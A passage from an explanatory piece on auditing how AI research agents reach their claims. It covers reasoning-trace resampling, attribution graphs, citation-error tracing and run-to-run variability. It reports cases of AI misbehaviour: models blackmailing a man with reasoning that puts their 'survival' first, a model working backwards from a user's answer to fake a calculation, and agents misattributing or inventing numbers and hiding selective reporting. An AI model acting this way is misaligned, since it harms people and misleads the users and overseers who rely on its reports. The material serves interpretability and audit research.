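The last score is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75. Without step 3 the score would be less than half as high, because in 40 of the continuations the model effectively put S back. The score doesn't show which answer S favours, so the investigator also needs the counts. The score is also infinite if some answer occurs without S but never with it, which is a real possibility with only 100 continuations.

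Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 reasoning texts by DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a correct and an incorrect one for each of ten difficult maths problems. Sentences in which the model set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most effect on the final answer, while those in which it recalled facts or did calculations had less.

An older method gives a different ranking, with calculations as the most important sentences. It interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Before the model writes "8 ÷ 20 = 0.4", it may be unable to give the right answer, so this method gives that line a high score. But replacing the line changes little, because once the model has decided to divide by the untreated rate, it will almost certainly do the calculation later. An investigator should look at the plan to find out where the 40% was settled, and at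 the calculation to find an arithmetic mistake.

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four binary digits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model switches to converting the number to decimal. The conversion gives 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. In resampling, the chance of a correct answer falls over the sentences before the thirteenth and then rises sharply. The older method misses this turning point because the model can't yet give the right answer when it has proposed the conversion but not done it.

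### Steps that come back

Discarding equivalent sentences doesn't fully prevent repetition, since the model may make the same point several sentences later. In a follow-up, Macar and colleagues keep resampling until the content no longer appears anywhere in the rest of the reasoning. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they measure the sentence's importance only in continuations without that content.

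In one experiment, four reasoning models could blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair, and sometimes did. Some of their reasoning contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These statements were the easiest to remove, and removing them barely changed how often the models chose blackmail (importance scores of about 0.001–0.003), even though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail had more effect. The stated reason may therefore have been closer to a justification for a course the model was already likely to take. The same could be true of a sentence in a research tool's reasoning that explains why it trusted one study over another.

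In the follow-up, sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns had little effect on the decision when the researchers wrote them by hand or copied them from other reasoning texts. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A manual edit that doesn't change the decision is therefore weak evidence that the step didn't matter.

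Resampling takes a lot of compute. The maths texts averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations for each sentence would come to about 14,400 per text. Bogdan and colleagues stopped testing once the model had settled on an answer, and an investigator could save more compute by testing only the sentences around the claim. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores don't properly handle answers the model could have reached by several routes. Duplicate passages in a context cause the same difficulty.

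### What users of commercial products see

Sentence resampling requires the original reasoning text and a model that will continue from any point in it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has both, but users of commercial models usually have neither.

According to OpenAI's 2025 documentation, developers can't see the raw reasoning of its reasoning models but can request a summary. Google likewise offered summaries of Gemini's reasoning. Anthropic's interface returned Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in full, but for the Claude 4 models it returned a summary written by a different model. The research tool may show its users less than developers receive.

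A summary adds another step that can lose information. Suppose the reasoning mentions the press release once, in the middle of a long calculation. A summary such as "the model compared relapse rates from two studies" could be fair but omit that mention, which an investigator needs. Even a perfect summary would also lack anything the reasoning itself left out.

### Looking inside the model

An investigator with access to the model's internal computation doesn't have to rely on what it wrote. They can, for example, block attention to a sentence, as in AT2's ablations, and measure how the probabilities of later words change. In the binary-digits example, Bogdan and colleagues used this method to link the decision to recheck the answer to the discovery that 19 and 20 disagreed, and that discovery to the explanation of the mistake. Across all 20 texts, though, the method's scores for pairs of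 sentences had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy, but it is too low for either method to confirm a particular link found by the other.

Another technique, the logit lens, translates the network's intermediate results into the words they make most likely. Zaman and Srivastava use it to track concepts related to a hint through the layers when the written reasoning doesn't mention those concepts.

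Attribution graphs are more ambitious. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). A graph shows how the model arrived at one output for one prompt, and making one involves five steps:

1. Train a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using features, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to something recognisable, such as a particular city or numbers ending in 6. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers used 30 million features.
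2. Run the original model on the prompt and record which features are active. Add a correction wherever the imitation differs from the original, so that the two match exactly on this prompt.
3. Hold the model's attention weights at their recorded values. The direct effect of one feature on another is then its activity multiplied by a fixed weight.
4. Trace these effects back from the output to the words of the prompt, remove the weakest, and group similar features by hand.
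5. Test the resulting account by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

Step 3 allows the contributions to a feature to be added together. In an invented example, a feature that responds to "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" receives 2.0 from a feature for the final 6, 1.5 from one for the final 9 and −0.5 from everything else, for a total of 3.0. The original network as a whole can't be broken down this way, because the effect of one part generally depends on all the others.

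One prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph has a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step, although it never wrote the state's name.

### Addition and the model's account of it

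For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer. The other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, and add the tens.

The explanation is correct arithmetic but describes poorly what the model did. The model saw many human explanations of addition in training, and it could learn to add without learning to describe its own method. The result suggests that a research tool asked afterwards how it calculated 40% would mostly describe how people calculate percentages. It doesn't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally unreliable, because this model gave its answer first and explained it when asked.

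Lindsey and colleagues also studied a case in which the reasoning came before the answer. The model had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user said they had got 4. The model wrote down a value for the cosine and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The graph showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to choose a cosine that would produce it. A hint experiment would show only that the hint changed the answer and that the reasoning didn't mention it, while the graph also shows where the hint entered the calculation.

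### Does the graph explain the right model?

One objection to attribution graphs is that they describe the imitation, which may produce its output in a different way from the original model. The corrections in step 2 guarantee only that the outputs match. A large correction also represents computation that the graph doesn't explain.

Lindsey and colleagues accept this and treat each graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test on the original model. This is a good answer for the links they test. The change from Austin to Sacramento happened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, which would be hard to explain if the Texas features existed only in the imitation. But the researchers test only selected groups of features, and a successful test of one path leaves the others as hypotheses.

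The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. The prompts were short, and interpreting the graph for even a few dozen words took hours. A research tool may have many thousands of words in its context when it writes a claim.

The method fixes the attention weights instead of explaining them, which particularly limits what it can explain about retrieval. The graph can show that information from the paper on untreated patients contributed to "40%", but not why the model attended to that paper and not to the press release.

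## Tracing a claim through summaries, agents and calculations

Attribution graphs and sentence resampling explain what one model did with one input. In a deep research agent, that input is often text that other models wrote, so an investigator has to trace the claim through those earlier texts too. Software can trace a quotation by searching the sources for the same words, but a summary is harder to trace because it changes the words and may combine several documents.

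Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, describe a company report saying that the company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One intermediate text mentions the first purchase, another mentions the second, and a third describes the company's strategy. The whole claim is supported only when these texts are combined, so checking it against each one separately would reject it. Separate checks could also require a lot of computation, since one process in the paper produced over 100,000 intermediate texts.

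VeriTrail works backwards from the finished text. A model selects sentences that bear on the claim from the last step's inputs, then checks whether together they support it. The software repeats this with the texts those sentences came from until it reaches the original documents. If an agent's notes support the claim but the documents used to write them don't, the error probably occurred when a model wrote the notes. The software also keeps any evidence it finds in an original document. Otherwise, a claim based on one document and one summary would lose the document's support as the search went further back.

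### The 40% figure in full

With 40 relapses among the 200 untreated patients and 24 among the 200 treated patients, the reduction is:

(40 − 24) / 40 = 16 / 40 = 40%

The counts are enough here only because the groups are the same size. The formula generally needs the rates, which are 20% and 12%. If the 24 relapses had occurred among 300 treated patients, the rate would be 8% and the reduction 60%, but the counts alone would still give 40%. If a summary gave the number of relapses without the group sizes, readers couldn't check the figure.

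The calculation from both papers is valid, but the figure would still fail a check against either paper alone. The sentence's claim that the treatment "cut" relapses depends on an assumption about the patients as well as on the calculation. A sufficient record would contain the following.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| First input | 40 of 200 untreated patients relapsed, with the passage and a snapshot of the paper |
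| Second input | 24 of 200 treated patients relapsed, with the same details |
| Formula | (untreated rate − treated rate) / untreated rate |
| Result | 0.40, reported as 40% |
| Assumption | The groups were comparable, with similar patients, equal follow-up and the same definition of relapse |
| Grounds for the assumption | Passages that describe both groups, or a statement that there are none |
| Method | Code with its saved output, or arithmetic that a model wrote as text |

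Suppose one team followed untreated patients for two years and the other followed treated patients for one year. The arithmetic would be the same, but the shorter follow-up could explain the lower count among treated patients even if the treatment had no effect.

The 40% reduction is also subject to chance. The treated group's relapse rate is 0.6 times the untreated group's, and the usual standard error for the logarithm of this ratio is √(1/24 − 1/200 + 1/40 − 1/200) = 0.238. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.38 to 0.96, so the reduction could plausibly be from 4% to 62%. A report that gives only "40%" omits this uncertainty, even if both inputs and the formula are correct.

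### Following a sentence back to the agent that got it wrong

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a method for finding where a citation error entered a report. The systems they studied divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses retrieved pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The software starts with a sentence in the report that lacks adequate citations and compares it with the inputs of the agent that wrote it:

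1. A model copies out all the passages in those inputs that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it together, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. The model identifies the citations that belong to each passage, and the software removes passages without any. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. The model identifies the citations that belong to the sentence itself. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
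4. The software keeps only passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support the sentence, the error is insufficient citations.
5. If the sentence passes, the software finds the agent that wrote each remaining passage and repeats the test on the sentence containing it. The search ends at an error or at an original document.

The 40% sentence could fail in any of the four ways.

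| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The notes contain both relapse rates, but the report gives a reduction of 60% |
| Uncited input reliance | The note on untreated patients doesn't name its source |
| Uncited output | Both notes name their sources, but the sentence in the report has no citation |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence cites only the paper on treated patients |

Hirsch and colleagues found a real case much like the one in the last row. A researcher agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC's $1 billion investment in AI was about 0.5% of its annual fee income, and cited a press release. The press release included the investment but not the percentage, which came from other documents that the agent had read but not cited.

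The method can miss errors in calculated figures. Before testing a sentence, the software uses a model to determine whether the sentence needs a citation, and the model's instructions exempt reasoning based on information given earlier in the report. If the report has already stated both relapse counts, the software may skip the 40% sentence without checking the calculation.

"Hallucination" here means only that the agent's inputs don't support the sentence. For example, the orchestrator wrote a sentence about a Japanese study of food safety that included points missing from its inputs, though some of them appeared on the page it cited. The model may have known those points from training. If a sentence passes the test, the agent's inputs support it, but the model may not have used that support.

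### Errors in three open systems

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three of the top-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench, using 20 of the benchmark's questions. Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent use stronger models for the orchestrator than for the researcher, while TrajectoryKit uses the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout. The first row gives citation recall for the finished reports, and the next two give error rates for sampled sentences from each agent.

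| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Orchestrator's sentences with errors | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
| Researcher's sentences with errors | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Report errors traced to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Report errors that are hallucinations | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

The causes of the low recall differ by system. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open, so the researchers counted those citations as missing. Better software could replace some of these citations with the web addresses stored in the notes.

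Summarizing several documents together seems to introduce more errors than summarizing one. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages had errors in 0.9% of sentences, compared with 62.0% for AI-Q's summaries of several search results. Different models wrote the two kinds of summary, so combining documents may not explain the whole difference.

The 84.7% for AI-Q is better read as the share of errors for which the orchestrator made the last mistake, not the share that began with the orchestrator. The software searches backward and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher agent invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the software would attribute the error to the orchestrator without examining the researcher's note. Errors in AI-Q's researcher notes are common enough that this could happen often.

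The method can find a much earlier mistake that every later agent copied faithfully. In one AI-Q run, a search summary included the claim that a new US Space Force office would put tracking data from the region between the Earth and the Moon into shared databases. None of the retrieved pages contained it. The researcher agent repeated the claim with links to real articles, and the orchestrator repeated it with three links. Both agents passed their own tests because their inputs supported what they wrote. In another run, a researcher agent invented a procedure for scheduling cloud computers, including commands. The orchestrator reduced it to a vague recommendation, which made the invention harder to notice.

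To validate the method, two people independently classified each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The software assigned the same label as the people in 76% of cases and chose the same supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. Hirsch and colleagues argue that checking the labels and passages also validates the full search, because moving from one agent to another requires no further judgment by a model. But errors can still accumulate. If each of three steps had an independent 75% chance of finding the right passages, all three would be right only 42% of the time. The instructions for the human check cover only sentences in final reports, so the accuracy of the earlier steps is less certain.

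The researchers then tried two changes to AI-Q. One replaced the researcher agent's notes with extracts from the pages they cited, and the other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information. On 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% with the first change and to 69.6% with the second, while ratings of report quality hardly changed. These gains are promising but uncertain, because each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 percentage points. The unmodified AI-Q's recall was 58.7% on the original 20 questions and 64.5% on all 50, a difference as large as the gains.

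After the second change, sentences without any citation fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so other kinds of citation error became a larger share. The instruction may have partly replaced missing citations with incomplete ones.

### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

Agents that run experiments can also misreport their own results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, and 211 of these were results. They traced 158 of the 211 to the right result, while 47 appeared in the agent's files only in connection with something else and 6 did not appear there at all. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that 81% of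 unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to something else.

One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the score came from the method it was trying to improve on. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as the average of three. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the agents misattributed real numbers more often than they reported numbers with no source.

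The count alone is weaker evidence of misattribution than it looks. When the researchers altered numbers slightly to make them certainly wrong, 88% still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore probably have a match too and could be labelled "wrong source". One such match paired a reported factor of 1.57 with a log line recording a time of 1.57 seconds. Cases like the misplaced score of 0.9992 are much better evidence, because the number belongs to a closely related result.

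The same problem makes searching the files for a reported number almost useless as a check. The researchers therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number:

1. Extract each number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent from the paper, together with the surrounding words or table headings.
2. Find entries in the result files that round to the same number. For percentages, 0.40 also counts as a match for 40%.
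3. Score how well each entry's label and file path match the words around the number, and take the highest score.
4. Repeat the search with ten slightly different numbers as decoys.
5. Certify the number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

If C is the set of words around the number and E is the set of words attached to an entry, the score is:

score = |C ∩ E| / ( √|C ∪ E| × √|C| )

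For example, let C be {treatment, cut, relapses} and E be {treatment, relapses, reduction}. The sets share two words and contain four different words in total, so the score is 2 / (√4 × √3) = 0.58. The decoys protect against chance matches in files with many similar numbers. Without them, the checker would certify 18.9% of deliberately wrong values instead of 1.3%.

The checker certified 85 numbers in the labelled sample, and 78 of them (92%) were traceable. But in the submissions that the researchers set aside for the final test, it certified only about a third of the traceable numbers. More than half of the numbers it didn't certify there were traceable, so a failed check is no evidence that a number is wrong.

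The language model Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 numbers with a wrong source. The two methods work best together. Among the labelled numbers that hadn't been used for tuning, 51 of the 52 that both methods accepted were traceable.

The checker does no arithmetic. If an agent calculated the 40% in code and saved the result under a clear label, the checker could certify it. If a model worked out the figure while writing the report, no file would contain it, so the checker couldn't trace it, even if the files included both relapse counts. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers directly from result files instead of retyping them, which would also prevent many misattributions.

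The checker's results also suggest that a few correct headline numbers can make a paper look more traceable than it is. An LLM judge gave the agents opus-5.5 and sol-5.6 similar average integrity scores (93 out of 100 for opus-5.5), but the checker certified only 14% of opus-5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of sol-5.6's. The judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat the headline-number explanation as a hypothesis because they haven't labelled enough of opus-5.5's numbers to confirm it.

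### Kosmos and the accuracy of synthesis

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system from Edison Scientific that links every statement in its reports to a scientific paper or to a notebook containing the code for an analysis. A run lasts up to 12 hours and uses about 200 agent sessions, which together read about 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code on average. After each round of work, the system adds summaries of the results to a shared store, which it uses to plan the next round.

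Scientists judged the accuracy of 102 statements from three reports. The published percentages match the counts in the last column.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

Statements that interpret or combine results were the least accurate, which would make sense if errors enter when a system goes beyond its individual sources. But there were only 19 of these synthesis statements, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones, and independent evaluators found that it tends to overstate its claims.

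In a study of cooled mouse brains, for example, Kosmos found that certain molecules had increased and concluded that the cells were recycling them instead of making new ones. The data showed how much of each molecule was present at one moment, but not how fast cells made or used it. Mitchener and colleagues therefore don't consider the conclusion about new production definitive. A link to the notebook would let a reader check the amounts, but the reader would have to know that the conclusion also required the rates.

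The scientists who rated the statements reproduced each analysis or searched the literature themselves, without seeing the papers or code that Kosmos had cited. The results therefore measure whether the statements were true, not how often the links led to the right evidence. A true statement linked to an irrelevant notebook would have counted as accurate.

A statement's origin can also include work by people. For one of the paper's seven discoveries, the researchers preferred the results from an early stage of the run. They wrote new titles and summaries for those results and had the system generate a final report from these descriptions and the full run. Links from the finished statements to notebooks would omit the researchers' choice unless someone recorded it separately.

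### A record for each claim

Rasheed and colleagues propose a graph in which each reasoning step between the sources and a claim has its own entry. The entry records the inference, its type (deduction, induction or synthesis) and the model that made it. Links can mark support, contradiction, refinement or a prerequisite. In the relapse case, the two patient counts would link to a reasoning step that records the division, and that step would link to the 40% claim. The design has no separate place for the assumption that the groups are comparable, but a developer could add it as a prerequisite.

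The graph can represent this calculation, but provenance soundness, the proposed measure of citation quality, would reject it because it tests each cited source separately. A report that correctly cites both papers for the 40% figure would score 0 out of 2. Rasheed and colleagues also want the system to check claims during writing and keep unverified ones out of the report. If it used provenance soundness for this check, it would block a valid calculation. A better test would compare each reasoning step with all its inputs together, as Hirsch and colleagues do.

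Besides this untested design, Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention a similar 2026 proposal by Yin and colleagues, in which agents would record how each claim relates to their files. Yin and colleagues also described a checker but didn't implement it. VeriTrail and the work of Hirsch and colleagues show that software can test links between intermediate texts, but they don't show that a complete record of this kind would help readers find errors.

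### Contrary evidence that never reaches the report

Tracing backwards from a report's sentences can't find evidence that the report leaves out. Suppose the system also retrieved a trial in which the treatment made no difference. The searcher summarised it accurately, but the researcher agent left it out of its notes, and the orchestrator wrote the 40% sentence from those notes. That sentence could pass every test, and the tests would still miss the other trial because the report never mentions it.

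An investigator can find such omissions by taking each retrieved document and checking whether its main result appears in the next summary, then in the notes, then in the report. A trial may be missing for a good reason, such as a retraction or a different dose, so the investigator also has to find out why the agent left it out.

Selective reporting can mislead readers even when every number is traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. After the evaluators removed the rule-breaking selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. If the scores of 20 runs differ only by normally distributed chance, the best score will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the true mean. A record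 of the winning run would confirm its score, but a reader would need the other 19 scores to see that luck could explain it.

MS-Agent records only the disagreements that an agent detects. Its notes have a field for contradicting evidence, and its reporter agent can cite a conflict record that describes a disagreement and how the system resolved it. Hirsch and colleagues use these records to find the underlying sources, but they don't test whether the resolutions are reasonable.

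### Weighing sources without a rule

Even if a report cites all the relevant studies, a reader may not be able to tell how the system combined them. Suppose one trial with 400 patients found a 40% reduction and another with 1,200 patients found 10%. A simple average gives a 25% reduction, while weighting by the number of patients gives 17.5%.

| Rule | Reported reduction |
|---|---|
| Use the smaller trial because its patients resemble the user's | 40% |
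| Take a simple average | 25% |
| Weight the trials by number of patients | 17.5% |
| Use the larger trial | 10% |

A report could give any of these figures and cite real results from both trials. A sufficient record would therefore include the rule, the weights and the reason for choosing them. It should also show whether the system chose the rule before it saw the results, because after seeing them it could pick a rule that gave the answer it already favoured.

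MS-Agent's source-quality labels could help, but a label such as "high quality" doesn't determine how much weight a source should get. Rasheed and colleagues would record the reliability of each source and how the system resolved each conflict. If a model wrote its explanation of a resolution afterwards, that explanation would be only a declared reason. An investigator could test it by applying the stated rule to the same sources and checking whether the result matches the reported figure.

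### Several sources that copy one original

These tracing methods all stop at the documents that the system retrieved. VeriTrail treats those documents as true and checks everything else against them, and the search by Hirsch and colleagues ends when it reaches one. Suppose a press release reports a 40% reduction and four news sites copy it. A report could cite all five pages and have perfect citation recall and precision, even though the figure has only one source.

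Suppose a source is four times as likely to report a 40% reduction if the figure is right as if it is wrong. Five independent sources reporting it would multiply the odds that the figure is right by 4⁵ = 1,024. If four of the five were exact copies of the first, they would add no evidence, and all five together would multiply the odds by only 4.

Agents can create the same problem during a run. Three researcher agents may read the same page and write separate notes, and an orchestrator that receives only the notes may count them as three sources. Software can detect this if each note includes the page's web address. Copies at different addresses are harder to recognise, so an investigator has to follow references back to the original study and compare dates, wording and details.

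A shared mistake is especially good evidence of copying. If two pages both misprint 24 relapses as 42, they probably have a common source, whereas two independent studies might both correctly report 24. The record for a claim should therefore group pages that rely on the same patients or dataset and count each group as one source of evidence.

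## Re-running the system to test an explanation

Tracing a claim through an agent's notes can suggest an explanation, for example that the 40% figure came from a particular press release. To test the explanation, an investigator has to run at least part of the system again.

### Playback, repeat runs and altered runs

In a playback, software steps through the recorded run, using the saved output of every search, tool and model call instead of making new calls. This can confirm what happened and expose gaps in the record. If the software rebuilds a prompt from the saved search results and it differs from the saved prompt, either something is missing from the record or the software has changed. But a playback can't test whether a source influenced the conclusion, because it reuses the model's saved outputs. If an investigator deleted the press release from the saved search results, the playback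 would still end with the saved sentence about 40%.

In a repeat run, the live system gets the same question with nothing changed. Several repeat runs show how often the system reaches the conclusion, but they don't recover the reasoning behind the original run. As Rasheed and colleagues point out, the model may choose differently each time, and the log doesn't capture those choices.

The investigator can change one thing, for example by removing the press release, and re-run the system to test whether it influenced the conclusion. The investigator also needs repeat runs with nothing changed, to know how much the output varies anyway.

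It is often best to combine these methods by replaying the run up to the step of interest and letting the live system continue from there. Resampling a sentence of reasoning does the same thing within a single text.

### Why the same question produces different runs

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens. If p is a token's probability at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is:

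p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose an agent's next search query will contain either "relapse", with probability 0.7, or "recurrence", with probability 0.3. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "relapse" rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. The two queries may return different pages, so one random choice can change everything the agent does afterwards.

Running a model again on the same prompt can produce different text even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that Qwen3-235B, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

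The differences arise because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to server load. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the model's probabilities, which is enough to reverse a close choice between two tokens. A more common explanation is that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, but the researchers reject this for text generation because the same calculation on the same data gives identical results every time.

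The researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 texts were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the new method took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the fix to SGLang, software for running models on servers.

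With this remedy, any difference between the original run and an altered run must come from the alteration, as long as the sources, hardware and software stay the same. But it may not come from the alteration's content, because deleting even an irrelevant sentence could reverse a close choice. The investigator should therefore delete some irrelevant sentences for comparison.

Most users of commercial models can't control the server, and setting the temperature to 0 isn't a good substitute. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that coding agents' results still varied between runs at temperature 0, and in one case varied more than at 0.6.

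The agent's environment also changes between runs. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests of research agents need to control for continual changes to the web. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds smaller causes of variation, such as timeouts and rules for retrying failed requests. If a journal's server times out in one run, the agent may cite a news article instead.

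### Models that change or disappear

A replay months later may use a different model under the same name. Providers often offer both an alias, which is a name that moves to newer versions, and a snapshot, which is a name for one fixed version. *Silent Updates* (2026) compares nine providers. All offered versioned names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could keep using, and only two published a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently pointed to.

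*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked a GPT model for 18 months. A change to the service on 20 November 2024 shifted the model's prediction error by nearly half a unit within a day. OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4o-2024-11-20 has the same date, so the cause may have been an alias moving to a new version.

Even a snapshot doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares results from June and August for a model with a fixed version name. In June, the model used its reasoning mode in 59% of trials. The setting that later came closest to restoring its June behaviour used it in every trial. The provider's serving software can evidently change how a model behaves even if its weights stay the same.

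Providers announce retirements and redirects, but they may not announce changes to how they serve an existing model. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Google announced the retirement of gemini-2.0-flash on 18 February 2026 and shut it down on 1 June. It also scheduled requests for gemini-3.7-flash to go to gemini-3.8-flash from 8 October. Retirements and redirects appear in changelogs or on deprecation pages but not in the model's responses, so an investigator could replay a run on the wrong model without noticing.

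Once a provider retires a closed model, outsiders can still replay its recorded runs but can't produce new ones. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes the same point about published studies that used retired models. But anyone with enough computing power can keep running an open-weight model.

### How much research reports vary

Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. They compared each pair of reports with the Jaccard index, the number of items in both reports divided by the number in either. The median index was just over 0.01 for cited web addresses. The reports cited a median of 79 addresses, so a typical pair shared only about two. The median index was 0.12 for named entities, such as organisations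 and security products, so about a fifth of the entities in one report also appeared in the other, if both named the same number.

These results come from one prompt, and the reports may still have reached the same conclusions, because different pages can support the same claim. Pykälä and Kaski also couldn't tell how much of the variation came from the search and how much from the writing.

Other tests of search tools also found little overlap. Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold (2026), in *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision*, asked each tool the same psychology question twice. The Jaccard index between the two sets of sources was 28.0% for Consensus, 25.0% for ChatGPT, 17.6% for You.com and 11.8% for Perplexity. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports that different users of AI tools got largely different articles.

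Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, kept the search as constant as they could, using a service designed to return the same results for the same query. They ran an agent ten times on each of 20 questions. For answers, their measure is the chance that two runs disagree. For findings and citations, it is the average over all pairs of runs of:

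difference = 1 − |A ∩ B| / √( |A| × |B| )

A and B are the sets of findings or citations in the two reports. The researchers then tried to make the agent more consistent by requiring a fixed format for its summaries and reasoning, and by keeping only the early search queries that appeared in several attempts.

| | Original agent | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in answers | 0.62 | 0.38 |
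| Difference in findings | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Difference in citations | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy of answers | 24% | 36% |

The average of the three differences fell by about a third, from 0.69 to 0.47. The paper reports this as 22%, which is the fall in percentage points. Even the improved agent gave different answers in 38% of pairs.

Zhai and colleagues also tested at which step randomness affects the answer most. They ran a smaller model at temperature 0 except for one part of one step, where they raised the temperature to 1. Averaged over the three parts they tested (queries, summaries and reasoning), two runs disagreed on the answer 55% of the time when the randomness was in the first step, 40% when it was in the second and 35% when it was in the third. An investigator who reuses the recorded early steps and reruns only the later ones can therefore expect less variation.

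A system can reach different conclusions when it is re-run on the same evidence. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* had GPT-5-mini rate the risk of bias in the same scientific papers five times. All five ratings matched in 62% of assessments, ranging from 32% to 90% by type of bias. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed each of 20 datasets three times under each of two conditions. The strongest three agents reached the same conclusion all three times for 70–85% of the datasets, while Qwen3-32B did so for 45% in one condition and 15% in the other. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) ran 48 combinations of model, prompt and temperature ten times each on a data analysis task. Identical settings could give substantively different results, so they recommend looking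 at the distribution of results across several runs.

### Fourteen out of twenty

Suppose an investigator repeats the relapse question 20 times and the system reports a 40% reduction in 14 of the runs. The estimated rate is 70%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in such a rate, is:

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

If the system reaches a conclusion in 14 of 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for how often it would reach that conclusion is 48% to 85%.

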